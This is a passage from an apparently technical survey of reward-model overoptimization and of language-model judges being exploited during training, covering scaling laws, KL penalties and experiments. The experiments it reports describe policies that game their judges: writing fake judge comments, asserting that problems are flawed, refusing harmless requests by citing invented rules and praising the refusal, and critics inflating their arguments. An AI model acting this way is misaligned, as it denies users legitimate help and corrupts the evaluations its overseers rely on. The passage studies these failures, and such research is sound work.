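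Increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, increasing the verdict-only judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the gold rating by 163 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 72 percent of comparisons. With all four judges larger than this policy, the gold rating peaked between steps 430 and 460 of runs that lasted about 460 steps. With a judge that was the same size as the policy and reasoned before giving its verdict, the rating fell from a peak of 803 to 501 by the end of the run. These results suggest that a larger judge delays the decline, but the runs were too short to show whether a larger judge prevents it.

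### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit the same evaluator sooner than a smaller one. They had expected that it would, as it should if exploitation depends on how far the policy outmatches the evaluator. Against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, the 6-billion-parameter policy gained less gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy, partly because it started from a higher level. But both policies reached peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same for both.

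This comparison alone is weak evidence about equal capability, because both policies were at least 100 times larger than the proxy. The repetition with the 3-billion-parameter proxy is more informative, because one policy had less than half as many parameters as the evaluator and the other had twice as many. The results were similar, so whether the policy was smaller or larger than its evaluator made little difference. This supports the judge account over the gap account, but the evidence is thin because it covers only two policy sizes.

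*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. Policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters answered medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini judged which rubric items each answer satisfied. At the first checkpoint, a separate reference panel rejected about 39 percent of the items that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited. This share rose by about 25 percentage points over training for all three policies, although the larger ones earned more reward from the panel.

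The creative-writing results differ in one respect. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, as the gap account predicts. But the 8-billion-parameter policy also reached the highest peak, and when the 4-billion-parameter judge gave only verdicts, an 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until about step 450. These peaks are also measured in training steps, whereas the 2022 paper used KL divergence. A larger policy might move further from its starting point in each step without being better at exploiting the judge at a given KL divergence.

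### Why the laws do not share a scale

Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. PPO changes the policy in many ways at once, whereas the earlier arithmetic on rare errors, which might suggest the opposite result, described a method that only makes an error more common.

This is why Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by KL divergence. A divergence of 10 nats is extreme for best-of-n but may be unremarkable for reinforcement learning. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two rewards but later reached a higher peak gold reward.

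### Tests with other models and methods

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the main trends with open models from the Pythia family and a different gold model. For best-of-n, the researchers added noise to 25 percent of the training labels because overoptimization was otherwise difficult to observe with the number of samples they could feasibly draw. A decent evaluator may therefore show little overoptimization when the number of samples is limited.

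The next extension was to direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy directly on a fixed set of human comparisons, without a separate evaluator. DPO is the best known of these. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used three such algorithms to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

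Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Training runs with loose limits on divergence often reached their highest quality after only a quarter of the data. The 2022 law for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. Such data can confirm that quality peaks but can't identify the exact equation.

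The smallest model deteriorated first, but this does not necessarily contradict the finding that policy size matters little. In direct alignment, the policy is also the reward model, because the training objective uses the change in the policy's log probability as a score. A larger policy is therefore also a larger evaluator, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of policy size from that of evaluator size.

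### How much optimization the data can support

The 2022 paper had no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. They found that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the base policy that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller limits the result.

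The derivation treats alignment as picking the best item from a large collection. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, a random fraction p of the responses are suitable answers. The policy chooses one of these based on the results of M comparisons.

The KL budget is one limit on the average gain. Without any information about quality, the average gain is zero. A standard inequality relating averages under two distributions to the KL divergence between them implies that the average gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

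The amount of comparison data sets the other limit. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and give the policy no information about any others. On average, about 2pM of the compared responses suit the current prompt. Even if the policy always chose the best of these, its expected gain would be at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), for the same reason that the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

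Aouad and colleagues also constructed a procedure whose gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit for large M and K. It compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses all M comparisons and ranks the responses completely. The policy then draws up to e^K suitable responses from this set and returns the highest-ranked one.

The result suggests a KL budget of about ln(pM). Best-of-n has a KL divergence of roughly ln n, so the useful number of samples grows at most in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The reward grows far more slowly. Increasing M from 1,000 to 1 million doubles ln M, which raises the limit on the gain by about 41 percent if p is close to 1.

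To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drew 8,192 responses from the base policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0 percent for ln M, 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M.

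The evidence is therefore strong for very slow growth but weaker for the square-root form. With noisy labels, the plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square-root form fitted significantly better than the alternatives. It also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a weighting of all 8,192 responses that imitates an ideal KL-penalized policy. They did not train any policies. They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results don't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

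Under both laws, gold reward grows with √K when the KL budget is the limit. The laws also agree about the peak if more data lowers β so that the KL divergence at the peak grows in proportion to ln M, while α stays the same. In the 2022 best-of-n law, the peak reward is α/2 times the square root of the KL divergence there, so it would then grow with √(ln M). Neither paper tested this directly.

The newer law describes a ceiling on gold reward, which a shortage of data imposes even on an ideal evaluator, but it does not explain why gold reward falls. In its theoretical model, the proxy reward of each response is the average gold reward that the data imply for it. A policy that maximizes this proxy also maximizes expected gold reward, so extra divergence neither helps nor hurts. The 2022 decline requires a proxy whose rewards differ from what its data imply, and β measures the damage from those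 errors.

The law also has no term for the evaluator's capability relative to the policy. The largest proxy had about as many parameters as the policy, and the same form explained 97.2 percent of the variation in its peaks. On this evidence, a developer who matches the evaluator to the policy in size will still face a limit set by the number of comparisons. Developers cannot use the law to calculate a KL budget in nats for a particular evaluator, because the budget depends on p, which nobody has measured.

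### What a gold model leaves out

None of these experiments can detect errors in the gold reward, which Gao and colleagues list as their main limitation. For example, in their riddle, the gold model scored the remark about potholes higher than "A sponge", so best-of-30,000 did better than best-of-10 by gold score.

In a more serious case from the creative-writing results, one of the strongest pairings of a 4-billion-parameter judge and policy produced the same opening line in 94 percent of the stories at its highest-rated checkpoint. The gold evaluator compares two stories at a time, so it can't penalize repetition across prompts. When Raychev and colleagues used a different 235-billion-parameter model to compare outputs from the two kinds of judge, the gold evaluator's apparent winner won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

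The policies in the 2022 experiments also did not plan against their evaluator. Gao and colleagues considered them too weak to do so and warned that the laws may break down for systems that can. Their curves describe how selection affects errors that a policy produces without trying to deceive. A policy that understood its evaluator could move directly to an error that ordinary training would take a long time to find, and the fitted β would then underestimate the danger.

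*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimizing against an evaluator: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising a prompt that it reuses. Wahi warns against fitting "a single universal law" to experiments with different tasks, evaluators and measures. KL divergence and the number of edits may be especially uninformative for prompt revision. For example, in a production system he had described earlier, one change to a prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the model's reasoning from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

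A small calculation in the same paper shows why the shape of the curve depends on which outputs the evaluator overrates. It compares two evaluators on the same policy and true rewards. The policy has five possible outputs, with an average true reward of 0.31. The first evaluator overrates two rare outputs, which the policy produces 3.5 and 0.5 percent of the time. Under best-of-n, true reward rises to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, much like the 2022 curves. The second evaluator overrates the most common output, which is worthless and makes up half of what the policy produces. True reward then falls from the first extra sample and approaches zero.

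Wahi gives one bound that applies to all three methods. If the evaluator's error always lies within a range of width W, optimization can widen the average gap between proxy and true reward by at most W√(KL/2). With W = 1, a policy that stays within 0.02 nats of the base policy can add at most 0.1 to the gap. But the bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful. For best-of-16, at 1.8 nats, it allows an increase of as much as 0.96.

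## Experiments with judges as capable as the policy, or more capable

Wang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using only the scores of a Qwen2.5-1.5B judge as the reward. The two models are close in size and solve about as many school mathematics problems. The judge accepted 56 percent of the policy's wrong answers before training and 98 percent during steps 101 to 150.

Most of the change happened early, and by about step 21 the false-positive rate was halfway from its starting value to 100 percent. Accuracy on the held-out problems never rose by more than about 4 points. By step 150 it had fallen from 61 to 43 percent, while the share of answers to these problems that the judge accepted had risen from 78 to 99 percent.

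Wang also trained the same policy against four other judges, with two to four runs per judge. In the table, the halfway point is the step at which the false-positive rate had risen halfway from its initial value to 100 percent.

| Judge | False-positive rate before training | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 | Halfway point | Policy's accuracy at step 150 (61% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
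| Qwen2.5-1.5B (matched) | 56% | 98% | step 21 | 43% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55% | 99% | step 30 | 46.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54% | 91% | step 45 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 78% | step 37 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 54% | step 90 | 61% |

The 7-billion-parameter judge degraded much less than the matched judge. Even so, its false-positive rate more than doubled, and the policy got no better at mathematics. With a weaker policy of 0.5 billion parameters, the same judge's false-positive rate rose from 16 to 47 percent.

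A control run shows that the 1.5-billion-parameter policy could have improved. When Wang replaced the judge's score with the true answers and changed nothing else, the policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95 percent interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller policy did not detectably improve even with true answers, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judges.

Accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairs of policy and judge. A developer could easily mistake this rise for learning. In each of the four pairs Wang examined, the policy's random samples had mostly become more like its single most likely answer, and the accuracy of that answer had barely changed.

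### Common errors from the start

The judges missed ordinary mistakes. An AI agent classified the first error in each of 220 accepted answers that the marking program counted as wrong, 20 from each of 11 pairs. The error was a wrong plan in 127 answers, such as one that left out a step, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. The answers read as fluent, confident solutions, unlike the empty phrases that judges have accepted from other policies.

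This experiment therefore does not test the argument about rare errors. In the first ten steps, about 51 percent of the policy's sampled answers were wrong, and the matched judge accepted 56 percent of those, so roughly 28 percent of all answers were mistakes that the judge would accept. With 64 answers per step, about 18 mistakes were rewarded at each step. By the bound given earlier, doubling the share to 56 percent requires a KL divergence of at least 0.17 nats, or a quarter of a bit. Training could do this by making the policy's existing mistakes more frequent, without having to find unusual ones.

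Wang's policies moved much further than such a minimum. The runs with the matched pair have no comparable measurement, but in two other pairs, by the time the false-positive rate had risen 30 percent of the way to 100 percent, the KL divergence was 5.0 to 7.3 nats in one and 13.5 to 15.8 nats in the other.

### The gap account and the judge account

How badly a policy exploits a judge depends on the judge's lead over the policy according to the gap account, and on the judge's own quality according to the judge account. The two accounts usually make the same prediction, because replacing a judge with a better one also increases the judge's lead.

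To separate them, Wang compared pairs in which the worse judge had the larger lead, which is possible when it faces a much weaker policy. Wang specified two such comparisons before running anything with the 3-billion-parameter judge. In the table, the judge's lead is Wang's log-odds measure of the capability gap. Depth is how far the false-positive rate had risen by steps 101 to 150, as a share of the distance from its starting value to 100 percent.

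| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Judge's lead | Judge's AUC | Halfway point | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | step 26 | 0.82 |
| First | 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | step 90 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | step 19 | 0.98 |
| Second | 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | step 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead over the policy fell sooner and further, the opposite of what the gap account predicts. In the first comparison, it reached the halfway point 3.5 times as fast as the other judge.

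The results for all 12 pairs are less clear. The rank correlation between depth and the judge's AUC is −0.69, with a 95 percent interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between depth and the judge's lead is −0.30, with an interval from −0.80 to 0.34. The stronger correlation with AUC seems to favour the judge account, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero. For speed, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

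Part of the difficulty is that Wang defines the lead as the judge's AUC in log odds minus a constant for each policy. Among pairs with the same policy, AUC and lead therefore rank the judges in the same order. Only differences between policies can distinguish the accounts, and there were just two policies, so adding more judges would not have helped much.

Comparing the two policies against the same judge gives mixed results. With the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, they reached the halfway point at almost the same time. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the stronger policy took 37 steps and the weaker one took 26. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the stronger policy took 90 steps and the weaker one took an estimated 190, but this difference nearly vanished when Wang used a threshold lower than the halfway point.

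Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, is smaller than its policy. The policy took slightly longer to exploit this judge than the matched one, and both judges' false-positive rates ended close to 100 percent. This doesn't suggest that a smaller judge is worse, but the two judges also differ in model family.

The evidence for the judge account therefore comes mainly from two comparisons, in one dataset, with small judges that answered Yes or No without reasoning first. This evidence also has little bearing on policies that are much more capable than their judges, where the gap account is most plausible.

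### A judge that the policy overtakes

Kenton and colleagues tested much stronger models on problems like those in an American mathematics competition for school students. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could reason before deciding, and the reward was the share of eight independent verdicts that accepted the answer.

When the judge alone supplied the reward, validation accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent. The judge solves only about 67 percent of these problems, and the policy started slightly below that, so a policy can surpass the judge that trains it. After the peak, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

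The researchers tracked the judge's errors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge's verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 if they are no better than chance. The coefficient declined steadily during training. The judge's weights never changed, so the decline came entirely from changes in the answers it was grading.

The policy learned to declare problems flawed, to write in an authoritative tone, and to add comments written as if by the judge. About 90 percent of its solutions contained these fake comments by 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

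The researchers then added a critic, which read each solution and argued against it before the judge decided. The critic was the same model as the policy, given different instructions, and training rewarded it whenever the judge rejected the solution. With the critic, the judge's correlation with the truth stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and largely stayed there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap.

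The critic also exploited the judge. Without a length limit, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

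The difference in peak accuracy is small and less certain than it looks. Pooling three runs without a critic and four with one, the researchers calculated a 99.87 percent probability that the critic raised the peak. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The runs with a critic also used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch to train the policy to solve problems, so some of their extra stability could come from gentler training.

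In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The policy then exploited it faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the policy reply to the critic helped more. With both, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge with a critic alone.

This result fits the gap account and the judge account equally well, because weakening the judge also put it further behind the policy.

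### Judges that reason before scoring

Mathematics is unusual because each problem has one right answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied open-ended requests, such as writing an essay. Their artificial gold reward was a score from 0 to 9 given by gpt-oss-120b, a 120-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. They used these scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

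The researchers trained some judges to output a score directly and others to reason first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning, and then were rewarded for matching its scores. The researchers used both kinds of judge to train three policies, with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.

Every policy trained against a judge that did not reason eventually received high scores from that judge and low scores from the gold evaluator. This happened even with the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was larger than any of the policies. With larger judges, the gold evaluator's scores peaked higher and declined later.

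Training with the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. The gold evaluator's scores rose along with the judge's, slowly at first and then rapidly from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. In the previous section's experiments, this would have counted as successful optimization.

The researchers then read responses from the 8-billion-parameter policy, Llama-3.1-8B, after it had been trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. The policy refused harmless requests, cited an invented rule that forbade exactly what the user had asked for, and added remarks praising the refusal as correct. All of the more than 100 responses they inspected used this strategy. The gold evaluator's prompt already warned against manipulative outputs, because similar tricks had appeared in preliminary runs. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target the new pattern,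 but the gold evaluator still failed to detect it.

The policy learned the trick by training against the 4-billion-parameter judge, never against the gold evaluator, but the trick also worked on the gold evaluator, a much larger model. This may be because the smaller judge had learned to reason by copying the larger one and inherited its blind spots. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without this copying, policies trained against those judges again scored poorly with the gold evaluator.

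The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which played no part in training the judge or the policy, so shared training can't so easily explain this result. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline. The policy scored 89.6 percent on creative writing, while Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, scored 85.2 percent. The policy scored only 39.1 percent on the benchmark's harder general prompts. Another version of the policy, trained with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared two responses at a time, scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on the harder prompts.

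GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both much more capable than an 8-billion-parameter policy, yet the policy's outputs exploited them even though it was not trained against either. The two other policies did much worse on Arena-Hard-V2, so transfer to judges not used in training is not guaranteed.

### One model as both writer and judge

When the same model writes and judges, the two are equally capable. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays over five rounds. In each round, one copy of the model scored the essay and gave feedback, and another copy rewrote it, with no training or best-of-n sampling. Human readers scored the same essays using the same criteria.

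The model's scores rose well above the human scores, which had fallen by the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4 in both roles, the model's scores were still inflated, but the gap was smaller and the human scores improved in the later rounds.

Another copy of GPT-3.5 that was given only one essay at a time produced scores close to the human ones, so capability alone cannot explain the inflation. When the writer and the judge were given different numbers of earlier rounds, the difference between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the writer and the judge to misread the criteria in the same way.

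More recently, Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own judgments. The model wrote several answers to each school mathematics problem, accepted or rejected each one, and was trained to prefer the accepted answers to the rejected ones. After two rounds, it accepted 94 percent of its answers, up from 72 percent, but its accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 65 to 91 percent.

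The new mistakes also fooled judges that had no role in the training. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family accepted 57 percent of the policy's wrong answers before training and 77 percent afterwards. Zhou also tried a panel of three judges from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three did. The panel accepted 44 percent of wrong answers before training and 55 percent afterwards. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward made the problem worse, because the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once.

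Zhou's experiment depends on the policy getting many answers wrong, because the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let the policy reason before answering, it started at 84 percent accuracy, and acceptance exceeded accuracy by only 9 points after training. A repeat with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model showed clear exploitation in three of five runs and none in the other two, so the outcome can depend on chance.

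Best-of-n sampling had a similar effect without any training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and judged them itself. Going from one candidate to 16 widened the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true success rate from 20 to 59 percentage points, while true success rose from 27 to 29 percent. This is exploitation without overoptimization, as the earlier analysis of ties predicts for a judge that can only accept or reject. It occurred at a KL divergence of at most about 1.8 nats from the original policy.

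Self-judgment can also work well at first. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model using as its reward the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost as fast as with true answers. When they kept training, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The model began to write formulaic solutions that repeated the final answer or asserted that it was the only logical conclusion.

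Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the true answer on 1 percent of the training problems largely prevented it.

The contrast with Zhou and Wang may be due to how much real improvement was easy to learn. In the self-judging experiment by Rentschler and Roberts, the model could gain 60 points from better answers. Zhou's policy gained only 3 points even when the reward was the true answer, and Wang's gained about 5. If better answers are easy to learn, the policy can spend early training mostly learning them, then turn to exploiting the judge once there are few left to learn. A short run would then make the judge look more robust than it is.

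However, a self-judge can improve alongside the policy, at least when its verdicts only supplement another reward. In *StraTA* (2026), an agent judges its own steps, and these judgments serve as an auxiliary reward. Their accuracy rose from 72.6 to 90.1 percent over the first 50 training steps, according to checks by GPT-5.5. But a mistake that GPT-5.5 shares with the agent would count as a correct judgment.

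### Slower, shallower or prevented

A better judge tends to slow exploitation. Wang's stronger policy took about 21, 37 and 90 steps to reach the halfway point with Qwen2.5 judges of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, respectively. Liu and colleagues also found that larger judges delayed exploitation, and Kenton and colleagues found that it happened sooner when they weakened the judge.

It is harder to establish whether a better judge also limits how far exploitation eventually goes. Wang found that exploitation reached less depth with the larger judge in each of three model families, though the evidence for one family was borderline. However, these runs lasted only 150 to 250 steps, and over so few steps a judge that is exploited slowly looks much like one that is only ever partly exploited. In Liu and colleagues' 1,200-step runs, all the non-reasoning judges were severely exploited by the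 end, regardless of size. Larger judges may therefore have shown less exploitation in short experiments partly because they delayed it.

The evidence that capability alone can prevent exploitation is weak. *RLSR* (2025) reports that policies quickly learned to fool small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, while GPT-4o was resistant. It suggests that, at least in formal reasoning, judges might become reliable faster than policies learn to deceive them. That is still possible, but the later result with GPT-4.1 shows that a strong judge can be vulnerable on open-ended writing, where it has no calculation to check.

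Changing how the judge reached its verdict did prevent exploitation. Zhou repeated the self-training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted that answer only if the two matched. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. It can accept a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate on those problems cannot exceed its own error rate. The policy cannot raise the false-positive rate by writing more persuasively.

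This protection depends on the judge's capability. In the programming experiment, committing to its own solution before judging made the 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. It helped an 8-billion-parameter judge, reducing the difference between acceptance and true success at 16 candidates from 38 to 23 points. A capable judge is thus much more useful if its procedure makes it apply that capability.

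The method also needs answers that a program can compare exactly. Two forecasts of what people would approve of on reflection might agree in substance but be worded differently, so a judge would have to decide whether they match. Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work.

### Why test accuracy is a poor guide to robustness

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of responses. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

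| Judge | Agreement on the fixed set | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasons, did not copy the gold evaluator's reasoning | 85.1 | low |
| 4B, reasons, copied the gold evaluator's reasoning | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasons, did not copy the gold evaluator's reasoning | 86.0 | low |
| 14B, does not reason | 87.8 | low |
| 8B, reasons, copied the gold evaluator's reasoning | 89.3 | high |
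| 14B, does not reason, uses the gold evaluator's rubrics | 89.7 | low |

Test accuracy did not predict the gold score. The judge with the best agreement led to low gold scores, and the one with the second-lowest agreement led to high ones. A high score in this table also does not imply good responses, because the policy inspected in detail earned its high scores by misleading the gold evaluator.

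Ordinary test accuracy has some value. In Wang's experiment, AUC before training was related to depth, and ranking by AUC put three judges held back for a blind test in the right order, which would happen by chance one time in six. But judges with similar AUCs could differ a lot in depth. With the smaller policy, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B had AUCs of 0.842 and 0.829 but depths of 0.67 and 0.85. Against the stronger policy, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B had AUCs of 0.697 and 0.702 but depths of 0.80 and 0.98.

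Higher test accuracy can even accompany worse results, as it did for the judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned. A score on a small test can also mislead when no policy is being optimized against the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted its prompt until it agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time on 15 code directories. With the same prompt, the judge agreed 51.9 percent of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

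A judge's accuracy depends on the answers it reads. The 14-billion-parameter judge in Zhou's experiment accepted right answers 38 percentage points more often than wrong ones before the policy trained, but only 17 points more often afterwards, although the judge had not changed. A fixed test set contains answers that a policy writes before it has learned what the judge rewards, so it does not measure the judge's accuracy on the answers the policy writes later.

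How quickly a judge gets worse as a policy trains against it may matter more than how good it is at the start. When Kenton and colleagues gave their weakened judge both a critic and a reply from the policy, its correlation with the truth started lower than that of the normal judge with a critic, but declined at a similar rate. The two setups reached nearly the same accuracy, although the lower start slowed learning. To measure the rate of decline, a developer has to train a policy against the judge and check the judge's verdicts against true answers during training.

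## Penalties and caps on departure from the base policy

Developers who train against an imperfect evaluator often penalize the policy for departing from the base policy. They reason that an evaluator is most reliable on ordinary outputs and makes its worst errors on outputs that the base policy almost never produces. A policy that stays close to the base policy should rarely produce those outputs, even if the evaluator is only as capable as the policy. How well this works depends on how rare the errors are, how large they can get, and how the developer measures closeness.

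### What a KL penalty optimizes

In symbols, the penalized objective described earlier is

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where E_π[r] is the average score under the policy π, π₀ is the base policy and β is the weight of the penalty. The policy that maximizes it is an exponentially tilted version of the base policy:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the base policy's outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) includes a short proof. Averaging the logarithm of π/π\* over the outputs of any policy π and rearranging gives

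E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

A training algorithm cannot sum over all possible outputs, so it estimates the penalty from the responses it samples. In the common method, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the algorithm subtracts from each token's reward β times the difference between the token's log probability under the current policy and the reference policy. The reward model's score is usually given only at the end of the response.

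The tilting formula depends only on the score, so outputs with equal scores keep their relative proportions. If a judge can only accept or reject, the share of accepted answers that are right therefore stays fixed. In the running example, that share is about 71 percent, compared with 60 percent of all answers. As β falls, the ideal policy's accuracy rises from 60 towards 71 percent. At β = 0.5 it is 69 percent, but the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, has risen from 50 to 88 percent because accepted wrong answers have displaced rejected ones. Even perfect optimization of the penalized objective therefore exploits this judge, though without overoptimization, since accuracy never declines.

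### When the penalty limits errors

The same identity limits how much error a policy can gain. An evaluator's error is sub-Gaussian with parameter s if, roughly speaking, its extreme values are no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Putting the error in place of the score, and using the fact that KL(π‖π\*) cannot be negative, gives

rise in average error ≤ β KL + s²/(2β)

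This holds for every positive β. The right-hand side is smallest at β = s/√(2KL), so

rise in average error ≤ s√(2KL)

If the error is normally distributed, a policy can reach this limit exactly. Adding one standard deviation of error takes at least half a nat, and adding 10 takes at least 50 nats. Best-of-1,000, at 5.9 nats, can add at most 3.4 standard deviations, and would add 3.2 if its scores were pure noise. Errors confined to a range of width W are sub-Gaussian with parameter at most W/2, which gives the bound W√(KL/2) that Wahi uses.

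The bound holds whether or not the error is independent of the true value, but it does not show whether the true value improves. In a separate theorem, Kwa and colleagues proved that the average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, the score has a continuous distribution, and the true value has no upper limit.

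This result gives limited support for penalties because, under its assumptions, weakening the penalty enough makes the policy as good as one likes, so there is no lasting overoptimization to prevent. Suppose the true value and the error are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. With a penalty of weight β, the optimal policy raises the average of each by 1/β, at a KL divergence of 1/β² nats from the base policy. When β = 0.5, both averages rise by 2. Doubling β halves both gains, so a stronger penalty reduces exploitation only by reducing improvement in the same proportion.

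### When a small KL divergence permits a large error

Heavy-tailed errors remove the limit. Suppose the probability that the error exceeds t is 1/t² for every t above 1. One base-policy output in a million then has an error above 1,000. Consider a policy that takes 1 percent of its outputs from this group and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its average error is higher by at least about 10, since a hundredth of its outputs have errors of at least 1,000. The KL divergence is only

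0.01 ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

With a sub-Gaussian error, 0.08 nats could add at most 0.4 standard deviations. Aiming for still rarer errors makes the same rise in average error even cheaper:

| Errors that the policy favours | Share of base-policy outputs | Share of new policy's outputs | Least rise in average error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | about 10 | 0.08 nats |
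| Above 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | about 10 | 0.01 nats |
| Above 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | about 10 | 0.00015 nats |

To raise average error by c through outputs with errors above t, a policy must produce those outputs with probability c/t. If their probability under the base policy is p, the KL divergence from the base policy is at most about (c/t) ln(1/p). This divergence approaches zero as t increases if p falls more slowly than any exponential, because ln(1/p) then grows more slowly than t. If p falls exponentially, ln(1/p) grows in proportion to t and the divergence does not shrink.

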